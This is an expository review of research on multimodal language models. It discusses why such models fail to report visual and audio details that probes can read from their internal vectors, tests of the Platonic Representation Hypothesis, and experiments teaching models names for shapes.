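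The score compares amounts of variation, regardless of what the variation means. A non-text direction might distinguish speakers, or its variation might correspond to nothing a listener would care about. As in the earlier example of an "image" made of two numbers, the part with the most variance can be irrelevant to a description.

Billa removed groups of directions from the 100 strongest and measured the change in loss, which is lower when the model predicts the target text better. The table gives the change in loss, with the share of variance removed in brackets:

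| Model | Non-text directions | Text-aligned directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | −1.4% (63.6%) | −0.3% (29.4%) | +0.3% (2.8%) |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.1% (97.6%) | +1.0% (1.8%) | +0.2% (0.1%) |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 | −11.1% (71.0%) | −0.07% (29.0%) | −5.1% (39.1%) |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | −0.5% (24.6%) | −0.7% (36.2%) | −0.2% (10.6%) |

The results for Qwen2-Audio fit the theory best. Deleting 97.6% of the variance made its predictions very slightly better, while deleting 1.8% along text-aligned directions made them worse. The largest effect was in the DINOv2 model, where removing 53 directions lowered the loss by 11.1%.

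In that model, however, removing 53 random directions also lowered the loss, by 5.1%. This may be because any reduction in variance helps the model. But the random directions seem to come from the same 100. If so, about 28 of them would have been non-text directions on average, and Billa's theory would also predict an effect about half as large. This control therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

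The results for text-aligned directions fit the theory less well. If a language model can extract information only along such directions, removing them should worsen performance. In the DINOv2 model, removing all 47 text-aligned directions among the top 100 made no detectable difference, and in Ultravox and the SigLIP model the loss fell slightly. The useful information may lie in the thousands of weaker directions that the experiment did not test, which Billa reports to be overwhelmingly text-aligned.

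A lower loss also doesn't show that the deleted information was useless for every purpose, because the loss depends on the text the model has to predict. A transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so a model could lose all information about who is speaking and still predict the transcript perfectly. Deleting the same directions before asking "Is this the same person as before?" might have a very different effect.

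Billa also measured how much the language model's loss changes when a vector moves slightly along each non-text direction. The loss was about as sensitive to these directions as to text-aligned ones (a ratio of 0.94). This suggests that non-text directions do affect the model's output, but not in a way that improves the text, even though the paper sometimes calls the model "indifferent" to them.

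### Two models that differ in their encoder

The Prismatic models let Billa change the encoder while keeping the rest of the design constant. If the theory is right, SigLIP's training on captions should make its vectors easier for the language model to use.

The differences are in the expected direction for most properties, but they are small. Between the adapter and the last layer, probe accuracy for object category rose from 80.4% to 81.9% with SigLIP and stayed at 79.2% with DINOv2, while repeated runs typically varied by more than one point. The clearest difference was in the number of objects in a picture, which Billa took from the image annotations because the captions lack it. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.7% with SigLIP and from 59.4% to 61.4% with DINOv2. DINOv2 gained more than SigLIP for words in the captions. No property that Billa probed became much less readable inside either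 model, so "collapse" is a strong word for what happens in vision.

Billa adds that encoders trained on captions achieve their good fit by discarding visual detail that captions leave out. The probes at the encoder's output show no sign of this for the three properties of this kind in the study. They scored 59.4% with SigLIP's vectors and 58.1% with DINOv2's for the number of objects, 65.4% and 66.7% for their size, and 47.8% and 47.0% for how widely they are spread. Texture and material might show a larger difference, but Billa did not probe them.

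LLaVA is also hard to explain. Its CLIP encoder learned from captions, yet 71.9% of the variance in its strongest directions is non-text, about the same as in the DINOv2 model. All three of its probes performed better as the representations passed through the language model. Billa did not include LLaVA in the removal experiment.

### Training a model to report emotion

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from changing the language model. Billa fine-tuned Ultravox on CREMA-D, a collection of 7,442 clips in which actors speak with one of six emotions, and left the encoder and adapter unchanged. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices alongside them.

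The model had to choose the emotion in each clip from a list of six words. Before training, it was right on 17.3% of 1,002 held-out clips, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing, and it answered "neutral" most of the time. After training, it was right on 61.8%.

A probe at the language model's last layer identified the emotion 55.7% of the time before training and 63.2% afterwards. The gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers shrank from 38 points to less than 2. A probe on the adapter's output, which training could not affect, scored 62.1%. So the fine-tuned model reported the emotion about as accurately as a linear probe could identify it from the vectors the model received.

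The original limit came from what the language model had learned to do with the vectors. It cannot have come from a lack of words, because "anger" and "sadness" were in the prompt both before and after training, and the model was free to write either. Nor did it come from the encoder, which did not change. Billa scored the model on predicting text tokens, as in any other language-model training, but the text now depended on the emotion.

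Shkolnikov's result with finger joints is similar. In both cases, the property could be named or measured, and someone had labeled thousands of examples. Neither result shows that training would help with a detail that nobody has a label for.

There are also reasons for caution about the emotion experiment. Billa describes the held-out clips as balanced by emotion, not as coming from new actors, so the training data may have included the same voices. A model that nearly always answers "neutral" may be strongly biased toward that word while its probabilities for the other labels still partly follow the emotion. Correcting that bias might have recovered part of the accuracy without any training. Billa also states that training on an ordinary text-centered task does not have this effect, but gives no figures. Even a model that answers "anger" correctly may be unable to say whether loudness,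 pitch or pace determined its answer.

### Can anything other than training help?

Billa concludes that non-text information is not available to a model without a training signal for it. Other experiments suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Billa gave models a recording and a transcript with one detail changed, such as "five cats" for "three cats", and told them to answer from the recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the altered transcript in 16.6% of cases, but in only 1.6% when an automatic transcript replaced the recording. On a subset of the questions, describing the altered transcript in the prompt as deliberately corrupted cut the rate from 19.0% to 3.8%. The weights were the same throughout, so the prompt alone determined how much the model used the sound.

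The information in that case was spoken words, which Billa's theory counts as text-aligned, so models can evidently fail to access text-aligned information too. Fine-tuning gave mixed results on this task. Training Ultravox's language model reduced the rate at which it followed the altered text from 49.4% to 25.5%, while training only its adapter raised the rate to 75.9%. Both lowered accuracy by about 25 points on questions with the recording alone.

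*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) describes another change that needs no training. The experimenters copied a model's internal values for the sound from late layers into earlier ones. When sound and text conflicted, accuracy judged against the sound rose from 0.35 to 0.46.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) offers a rival, nearly opposite explanation: visual vectors inside the language model can be too much like text. When the researchers translated the vectors for image patches into their nearest words, they got commas, "a" and "in". After they subtracted a component common to text, the nearest words for the same patches were "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". If that is right, bringing visual vectors closer to text does not always make visual detail more accessible, and distance from text is a poor guide to what a model can use.

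### Newer models

Several stronger models released since the five in Billa's study also show a gap between probes and answers. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) covers three audio language models, Audio Flamingo Next, MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio-R1. Probes identified spoken commands from the models' internal vectors with accuracies of 80.5%, 84.0% and 86.8%, and could still read relevant properties of the sound when the model's answer was wrong. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that take images, sound and text. Probes could detect when a question contained a false premise about the input, but the models pointed it out at most 16.2% of the time.

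Not every model keeps the information readable through the last layer, though, as the pitch probe on Gemma 4 12B showed. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe for sounds on the same model was 5.2% accurate at the input, 87.7% at layer 6 and 36.1% at the last layer. When such a model gives a wrong answer about a sound, researchers need to probe which layers still held the information in readable form before they can attribute the error to a failure of access.

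Billa's description of the language model as "text-trained" also fits some newer designs less well. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) suggests that language models trained on large amounts of multimodal data, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, may learn computations specific to visual tokens. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) offers some evidence that this can happen even when the loss covers only text tokens: the early layers of models without a vision encoder changed the visual vectors much more than the text vectors. Which visual details a model learns to use may depend more on whether the target text requires them than on whether the loss is limited to text, as the emotion experiment also suggests.

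### Goyal's conjecture about stronger language models

Billa expects the gap to persist in larger models as long as text dominates their training. Goyal (2026) conjectures in *The Expense of Seeing* that the penalty for taking in information visually may even grow as language models improve.

Goyal calls this penalty the Toll of Seeing:

toll = accuracy with the image replaced by text − accuracy with the image

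The replacement text has to contain everything in the image that matters for the question. For example, a hypothetical model might predict the next move in stock prices with 60% accuracy from a chart and 95% accuracy from a table of the same prices, a difference of 35 percentage points.

Goyal argues that the adapter lets through only a limited amount of visual information, while a stronger language model can do more with what it receives as text. As the language model improves, accuracy with the image would still rise, but accuracy with the text would rise faster. A stronger language model would also guess better from the wording of the question, which could hide the problem. Goyal calls this the "Divergence Law of Multimodal Scaling", but it is a hypothesis. The paper illustrates it with a sketched graph and reports no experiments.

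The conjecture cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly from text, any further improvement with images must reduce the toll. The conjecture also covers only tasks for which a sufficient text exists. Goyal excludes open-ended perceptual tasks, such as describing the mood of a photograph, which leaves out many of the details that are hardest to put into words.

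The closest test is *DISSECT*, a benchmark Goyal co-authored, in which Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions about chemistry and biology diagrams. In one condition, people had added labels to the image stating what it showed. In another, the model first described the image and then answered from that description alone.

In chemistry, the labels improved accuracy by 15.5 points for the smallest InternVL3 model (1 billion parameters) and by 12.2 points for the largest (78 billion), so the penalty shrank modestly with scale. This measure differs slightly from Goyal's because the models still received the image along with the labels.

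The descriptions account for the change. Answering from its own description instead of the image raised the smallest model's accuracy by 9.9 points and the largest model's by 6.5. The human labels added a further 5.6 points for the smallest model and 5.7 for the largest. The open models could evidently put into words some evidence that they failed to use when they answered directly, although the extra step also gave them more computation. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the description changed accuracy in chemistry by at most 0.8 points. These closed models are no longer current, but they had already nearly eliminated that part of the gap.

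Other studies of scale do not measure the full gap between accuracy with images and accuracy with equivalent text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, trained more than 150 vision-language models built on 34 language models and found that stronger language models gave higher accuracy on tasks with images. They did not measure accuracy with equivalent text, so the gap could grow, shrink or stay the same as language models get stronger. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters within older vision-language models. The larger ones did somewhat better, but the main pattern of losses in recognizing objects did not change.

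The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite of Goyal's conjecture. It holds that models' representations of images and text grow more alike with scale. If this is right, the distance in Billa's bound should shrink as models get larger. To settle the question, researchers would need to test a series of models of different sizes on the same questions, using images in one condition and equivalent text in the other. The questions would have to be hard enough that even the largest model makes mistakes with the text.

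## Whether visual and verbal representations can be mapped onto each other

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models trained on images and models trained on text are coming to represent the world in the same way. If so, the mismatched decoding that Billa describes should fade as models improve, and putting an image into words should get easier. Evidence from 2026 supports a weaker version, in which the two kinds of model represent broad categories similarly but finer detail differently. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that no linear map can match the two representations at any scale. Its experiments show a mismatch, but its theorem doesn't rule out the map that a model needs to describe an image.

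### The hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that models which become good at enough tasks will recover the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from photographs or sentences. They compare both kinds of data to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners there know of the world, because photographs and sentences are both produced by the same reality.

Huh and colleagues tested whether vision and language models represent the same content in similar ways, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images closest to the image in a vision model's vector space and the ten captions closest to the caption in a language model's. The score is the share of neighbors the two lists have in common, counting an image and its own caption as a match. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh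 and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues expected that a simple function would be enough to translate between aligned representations. But they noted that a caption cannot convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." Models can converge only on information that both have. Huh and colleagues were unsure whether this limit matters in practice.

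### What a linear map requires

Suppose one model represents *n* concepts by the vectors v₁ to vₙ, and another represents the same concepts by w₁ to wₙ. Gideoni and colleagues ask when a single linear map *T*, such as a matrix in an adapter, can take every vᵢ to wᵢ.

A linear map that preserves all distances exists if both models have the same similarity structure, meaning that vᵢ · vⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ for every pair of concepts, where vᵢ and wᵢ are the two models' vectors for concept i. For example, "cat" and "dog" would have to be exactly as similar in one space as in the other. If the similarities differ, no linear map can preserve all distances, but a linear map that changes some distances might still exist.

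The more general condition concerns linear relations. In an ordinary analogy, king − queen = man − woman. A generalized analogy is any weighted sum of concept vectors that comes to zero, such as zebra − horse − stripes = 0. The theorem is that *T* exists if and only if, for all numbers a₁ to aₙ,

Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

The condition is necessary because a linear map preserves weighted sums and sends zero to zero, so every linear relation in the first space must also hold in the second.

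Ordinary analogies alone are not enough, as a small example from the paper shows:

| Concept | First space | Second space |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both spaces, since A − B and C − D are both −1 in the first and both (−1, 0) in the second. But no linear map sends every point in the first space to its counterpart in the second. D is four times A in the first space, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), and D is at (4, 2) in the second space.

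A map does exist from the second space to the first, and it works by dropping the second number. Gideoni and colleagues compare that number to information that only one modality has, such as the lighting in a photograph. If the second space belongs to images and the first to text, then no map in this example can recover the image from the text, but the map from image to text works perfectly.

Gideoni and colleagues find analogies that hold for text but not for images, and infer that no linear map between the two can preserve concepts. By their theorem, however, such analogies rule out only a map from text to images. Ruling out a map from images to text, which an explanation needs, would require analogies that hold for images but not for text. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses nearest neighbors and reports a similar asymmetry, with vision models aligning toward language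 models more than language models align toward them.

### Measuring the mismatch

Gideoni and colleagues compared the similarity structures of images and captions using pairs of scenes from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity between the two images and between the two sets of captions. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97.

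Over the whole dataset, they calculated the root-mean-square difference in similarity between pairs of models. The table gives it as a multiple of the difference between two text models:

| Models compared | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two MiniLM text models | 1.0 |
| Two DINOv3 vision models | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and MiniLM | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
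| MiniLM and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The paper emphasizes that the mismatch between vision and text is about three times that between two text models, but both of its baselines compare a larger and a smaller model from the same family. The mismatch between two vision models from different families is more than three times as large as the one between vision and text. The measure compares raw similarities, so two models that rank every pair of scenes identically can still differ greatly if one uses a narrower range of values, which may be what happens with CLIP.

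*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), an earlier critique of the hypothesis, avoids this problem by using rank correlation, which ignores the range of values. The distances among photographs in two vision models from different families had a correlation of about 0.82. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of the level found between vision models, even with detailed captions. So the mismatch is real, though the threefold figure is a poor measure of its size.

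To test analogies, Gideoni and colleagues built a dataset called VisLingA. They took an established set of word analogies, downloaded about 5 to 10 images for each word from Wikimedia Commons, and averaged the images' vectors. The dataset has 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For each analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they computed B − A + C using the concepts' vectors and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. All the text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and all the vision models less than 45%. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

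The test favors text because people chose the analogies for words. Many pair capitals with countries, and a few photographs of Paris and France may not show any relationship that also appears in photographs of London and the United Kingdom. The dataset also includes words like "unreasonable" and "smartest". Gideoni and colleagues attribute the gap to such concepts and regard it as a lasting difference between the modalities. That conclusion is fair for capitals, but the result is little evidence about texture or shape, which photographs do show.

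In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on concepts from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs labeled by what they show. They fitted one rotation between each pair of models and compared directions between concepts, such as the direction from "cat" to "dog". The average cosine was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. A cosine of 0.49 is an angle of about 61 degrees, and unrelated directions would be close to 90, so the agreement between vision and language models is only partial even for things that people can photograph.

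The theorem is also difficult to apply to real models because it concerns exact relations, while analogies between real vectors hold only approximately. If a set of vectors has no exact relations, it meets the theorem's condition, and a linear map to any set of targets exists. This is probably true of 746 concepts in a model such as DINOv2, whose vectors have 768 numbers. But such a map may only match the concepts it was fitted on, so it is more useful to test whether it also works for others.

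### Leaving zebras out of the training data

To test whether visual and verbal representations can be mapped onto each other, Gideoni and colleagues trained adapters between a vision model and a language model that both already recognized certain objects. They removed five of these objects (zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes) from the paired images and captions used to train the adapter. With GPT-2 as the language model, the combined model named the missing object in 1.2% of test images, compared with 84.0% when the training data was complete.

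Real systems often use nonlinear adapters, which the theorems don't cover, but these did hardly any better. A small neural network reached 2.0% accuracy, and an attention layer reached 2.2%. The larger LLaVA-1.5-7B, tested on 15 missing objects, named them in 21.5% of images, compared with 87.3% after full training. Scale may explain part of the improvement over the smaller models, or the filter may have failed to remove some examples. Stricter filtering cut accuracy by about half.

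The scoring accepted only the object's name. Without zebras in its training data, LLaVA described one as a "black and white striped giraffe", and it described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. Both answers counted as failures, though most readers could tell from the first that the picture showed a zebra. The model could no longer connect the image to the right word, but it still described much of what was visible.

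The failure also doesn't show that the two representations cannot be aligned. An adapter trained on too narrow a range of objects would fail in the same way even if a good map existed. An accident in the study suggests that the missing connection is easy to learn. The researchers at first filtered out "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", which left in about 20 examples, and the model then recognized toothbrushes much more often. A small amount of relevant training had a similarly large effect with Billa's emotion labels.

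Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that a map between visual and verbal representations can work for concepts that weren't used to fit it. For each word or image class, they computed the direction in a model's internal vectors that most promotes that output. They used just under 600 class names to fit a rotation between the directions of language models and those of image classifiers trained without text, then tested it on 120 other names. In every pairing of models, adding a classifier's rotated direction to a language model made it more likely to produce the right name. But the effect was 20% as strong as that of the language model's own direction for the word, and the equivalent figure for mapping from language models to classifiers was 23%. About two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related classes. The shared structure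 seems to be enough to identify the right family of objects, but is much less reliable for identifying a specific member of that family.

### Alignment and other failures

Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the same misalignment causes several known weaknesses of vision-language models. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the vision encoder and measured how closely each encoder's nearest neighbors matched those of the language model. Versions with better-matched encoders tended to score higher on four tests that such models often fail, with tasks such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken and deciding whether two circles overlap. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

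The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't show that misalignment caused the failures. Other people had fine-tuned 26 of the 37 encoders, some for narrow jobs such as detecting watermarks or closed eyes. That fine-tuning may have removed general visual information, which would lower both the alignment and the scores. A causal test would improve the alignment without changing the encoder's visual information, then measure whether the failures became rarer.

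The paper also argues that a better adapter cannot help, because it cannot recover lost information. Its example is a picture filled with a single color, whose exact shade the caption "green" does not convey. But in this example the caption loses the information, while the adapter receives the image's vector, which may still contain the exact shade.

### Does the match improve with scale?

The strong version of the hypothesis predicts that alignment will keep rising. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. They also measured how many of their ten nearest neighbors the vision model DINOv2 and a language model had in common. The overlap fell from 13.5% in a pool of 1,024 pairs to 0.8% in a pool of 15 million. Two models of the same modality still shared at least 35%.

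Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the test causes at least part of this fall, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger pool. That is true, but having closer neighbors also makes the larger pool a better test of fine detail. In an illustration by Koepke and colleagues, the vision model's nearest match for a car is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

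The best evidence that the trend continues comes from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026). Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment with vision was only 0.26 with short synthetic captions, but 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a model had shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Because the study used pools of 1,024 pairs, it supports convergence on coarse structure but does not answer the objection about fine detail.

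Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that the choice of training examples matters more than scale. They trained a small text model to give similar vectors to different captions of the same image. With 109 million parameters, it matched DINOv2's neighbors better than a 72-billion-parameter language model did (0.184 against 0.154). The training method can therefore reduce misalignment, so the data alone doesn't determine it. They also built an image captioner in which only a single linear map was fitted on image-caption pairs. It produced reasonable captions, so a useful linear map from images to text exists.

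Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, models of different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation. One condition is that every observation fully determines the state of the world. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that captions do not meet this condition because they describe only part of a scene. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this gap. They call anything specific to one modality, such as a photograph's viewpoint, "nuisance" and prove that no rotation can match it across modalities.

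*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), which argues for convergence, suggests that vision and language models gradually discard details specific to their modality in favor of a shared code for meaning. An image encoder that did this would be easier to explain in words, but partly because it had discarded some of the visual detail.

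## Image models: what the representation contains and what the model says

Vision-language models can misstate details that their vectors contain. One proposed reason is that they compare things by name and so struggle with details that have no name. Names do help, but the evidence that missing names cause the failures is weaker than it first appeared. Models also make many mistakes about things that are easy to name, such as the color of a traffic light.

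### Worse than their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders on six tasks that need little knowledge beyond the image. In one task, semantic correspondence, a dot marks a point on an object, such as an animal's left leg, and the goal is to find the same part among four marked points on another object. The model received both pictures and a multiple-choice question. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the dot with its vectors for the four options and picked the most similar. Only the depth task required training. For that task, they fitted a small network that uses the encoder's vectors to estimate distance.

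The table gives the accuracy of a model built on the DINOv2 encoder. Guessing would score 50% on depth and art style and 25% on the three matching tasks.

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same part of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching the same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
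| Deciding which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On four of the six tasks, giving the model the pictures improved its accuracy by less than half a point or lowered it. Models built on three other encoders also did much worse than the encoders alone. So did Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder and language model together.

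Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. To test whether the adapter or the language model destroys the visual information, they repeated the same comparison of vectors at later stages. It still worked after the adapter and in most layers of the language model, with some sharp drops at the last layer. To test whether the models misunderstood the question, they trained up to ten extra vectors to place before the prompt, using 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy improved only slightly.

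The remaining explanation was that the language model fails to use the information it receives. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model alone helped more than fine-tuning any other component alone. It also corrected the model's bias toward certain answer letters regardless of the image, which fine-tuning the encoder did not. These results fit Billa's account of mismatched decoding.

Sometimes, though, the language model can compensate for a weaker visual representation. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the exchange of information between the vectors for different image patches. In three models with CLIP encoders, the language model could largely make up for the loss.

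### Keypoints with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models leave some visual information unused because they turn visual information into words and then reason with those words. This works for a bicycle pedal, but not for the joint between the head tube and top tube, which has no common name.

They tested this using semantic correspondence on SPair-71k, a collection of paired photographs in which people have marked the same keypoints on every object of a category. They sorted the keypoints by hand into those with well-known names, such as pedals and seats, and those without. This gave 11,362 questions with a named reference point and 11,792 with an unnamed one.

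Each model answered in two ways, directly with a letter and after reasoning in words. A probe then compared the model's internal vectors for a 30-by-30-pixel square around the reference point with those for the four options. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Reference point | Direct answer | After reasoning | Probe | Probe minus best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 points |
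| Unnamed | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 points |

The probe also did worse on unnamed points, so these are somewhat harder to match by sight, but the model's accuracy when answering fell much more. Six of the eight models had a wider gap between probe and answer accuracy on unnamed points. The two exceptions, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B, were close to guessing when they answered directly.

Qwen3-VL-2B's written reasoning suggests how names help. Given a point on the nose of an aircraft, the model wrote that the reference was on the "nose cone", described the four options, and chose the one it had also described as on the nose cone. Given an unnamed point on a car, it wrote that the reference and two of the options were at the top of the rear window. It chose one of those two options, which was actually at the bottom of the window.

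### Shapes and faces

Named parts may also be easier to tell apart than unnamed ones, so Shahgir and colleagues built simpler tests. In one, the model saw two pictures of four shapes each and had to find the shape in the second that matched a marked shape in the first. The shapes were either familiar, such as stars and circles, or "squiggles", smooth curves that a program drew through random points.

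Qwen3-VL-8B matched familiar shapes almost perfectly. On squiggles, it was right 57.1% of the time when it answered directly, but only 37.7% when it reasoned in words first. The probe scored 86.1%, so the model's vectors contained most of the information it needed, yet reasoning in words made it less accurate. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B wrote that the marked squiggle had a "roof-like" structure at the top and that only one option shared it, then chose that option, which was wrong.

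The results for faces were less clear. The researchers used celebrities that each model could identify and computer-generated people whom no model could know. Qwen3-VL-8B did better with celebrities (85.2% against 65.7%), but so did the probe (92.8% against 74.1%). The gap between the probe and the model's answers was almost the same for celebrities (7.6 points) and computer-generated people (8.4). Unfamiliar faces seem to be harder for this model mainly because its vectors distinguish them less well.

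Familiar shapes have the same weakness as a control, because a star and a circle differ far more than two squiggles do.

### The logit lens

Shahgir and colleagues also looked for names inside the models, using a method called the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its last layer's vector into scores for the entries in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector **h** from an earlier layer *l*:

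scores = W_out **h**ₗ

where W_out is the model's own output matrix. The entry with the highest score is the word that the vector most strongly supports at that point.

In Gemma 3 12B, the top entries for a vector from a picture of a star were unrelated words such as "and" and "in" until about layer 30. Words like "triangle" and "pointed" then appeared, followed by "star" at about layer 34 and "five" in the last layers. A photograph of the singer Jungkook produced his name and then the name of his group, BTS, while one squiggle produced "legs".

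To measure this over many images, they collected the top words for all the vectors belonging to each shape and calculated how little two shapes' sets of words overlap:

D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one shape yields "star", "pointed" and "shape", and another yields "circle", "round" and "shape", the two sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. In both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, distances were larger for familiar shapes and faces than for unfamiliar ones from layer 4 onward.

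This shows that names become available inside the model for things it can name, but not that the model used them to answer. The lens can return only vocabulary entries, so even a vector that recorded every curve of a squiggle would come out as "legs" or some other poor match. A meaningless word shows that the detail has no close match in the vocabulary, but the detail may still be in the vector.

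### Teaching names to shapes

If missing names cause the failures, then supplying names should help, even arbitrary ones. The researchers taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B a name for each of ten squiggles, using questions about single pictures, such as "What is this shape called?" They never trained the models to match shapes across two pictures. Afterwards they gave them the matching task:

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
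|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of objects, such as "brick" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All three kinds of name helped both models. Qwen did best with object names and Gemma with random strings, so it is unclear whether familiar words work better than new ones.

Learning the names may not explain all of the improvement. The models also saw many pictures of these ten shapes during training, and the probe became more accurate too, which means that the vectors had changed. Training another copy of the model on the same pictures with randomly shuffled names would help separate the two effects. If that copy also improved, familiarity with the shapes would account for part of the gain.

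### Training on the comparison itself

Shahgir and colleagues then trained the original models directly on the matching task with 1,000 pairs of pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on squiggles it had never seen rose from about 29% to 98.7%, compared with 86.0% after being taught names. Although its training included no mazes, it also scored 90.5% on medium-sized mazes and 62.8% on the largest ones, up from 24.0%.

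The model could not have learned names for shapes it had never seen. The words decoded with the logit lens for the squiggles were also less distinct than after the training with object names, even though accuracy was higher. Both results suggest that the model had learned to compare the shapes by sight, and that models can do this without words if their training requires it.

The benefit also extended to photographs, but it was larger for keypoints that have names. Accuracy rose by 15.7 points on named keypoints, from 36.6% to 52.3%, and by 5.7 points on unnamed ones, from 32.4% to 38.1%. If the model had simply become better at comparing by sight, the unnamed keypoints should have gained at least as much. Names, or the visual distinctness that tends to go with them, still seem to matter in photographs.

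### A correct match and an empty explanation

These training methods improve the answers but may do little for the explanations. After learning that one squiggle was called "brick", Qwen3-VL-2B correctly matched it and explained that both shapes were a stack of bricks. It may well have found the match this way, but a reader who hasn't learned the name can't learn anything about the squiggle from the explanation. The model also described the object as "a rectangular block with a roof", which fits the usual meaning of "brick" better than it fits the squiggle, a tangle of curves.

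The training did nothing to prevent this. In one exercise, the model had to describe the shape called John, and the expected answer was that the name derives from the Latin "Iohannes".

The model trained directly on matching was even less likely to learn to describe a squiggle, because its training rewarded only the correct letter. If asked to explain its choice, it could correctly answer, "Option C has the same shape as the reference," but that would be as uninformative as answering that something near the handle of the mug looks different.

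A squiggle can still be described, however. A program drew it through 30 points, so 30 pairs of coordinates would specify it completely. An explanation of the model's choice could be much shorter, because it only has to distinguish the right option from three others. "Both have a narrow loop at the lower left" might be enough. To give that explanation, the model would have to find such a feature and report it accurately, but it can choose the right letter without doing either.

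Some evidence suggests that learning to compare can improve descriptions when suitable words exist. Shahgir and colleagues showed the trained model pairs of scenes with small changes in the color, size or position of objects and asked what had changed. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 10. The average rose only from 4.5 to 5.1, but the share of replies with a score of 8 or more grew from 24.7% to 33.1%.

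### Did the probe have an unfair advantage?

In the matching tasks, Shahgir and colleagues gave the probe the exact regions to compare, while the model had to find the markers, work out which one was the reference, compare the regions and connect the result to a letter. They also reported the probe's accuracy from its best layer. Both choices could make the gap between the probe and the model look larger than it is.

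In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) found that choosing the best layer on separate data changed the score of this kind of probe by at most 1.8 points. The location of the regions mattered much more. In Zhang's version of the shape task, the correct option was an exact copy of the reference, so a probe given the regions' locations could succeed by matching pixels. The probe scored 100% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and its score was already close to that at the encoder's output.

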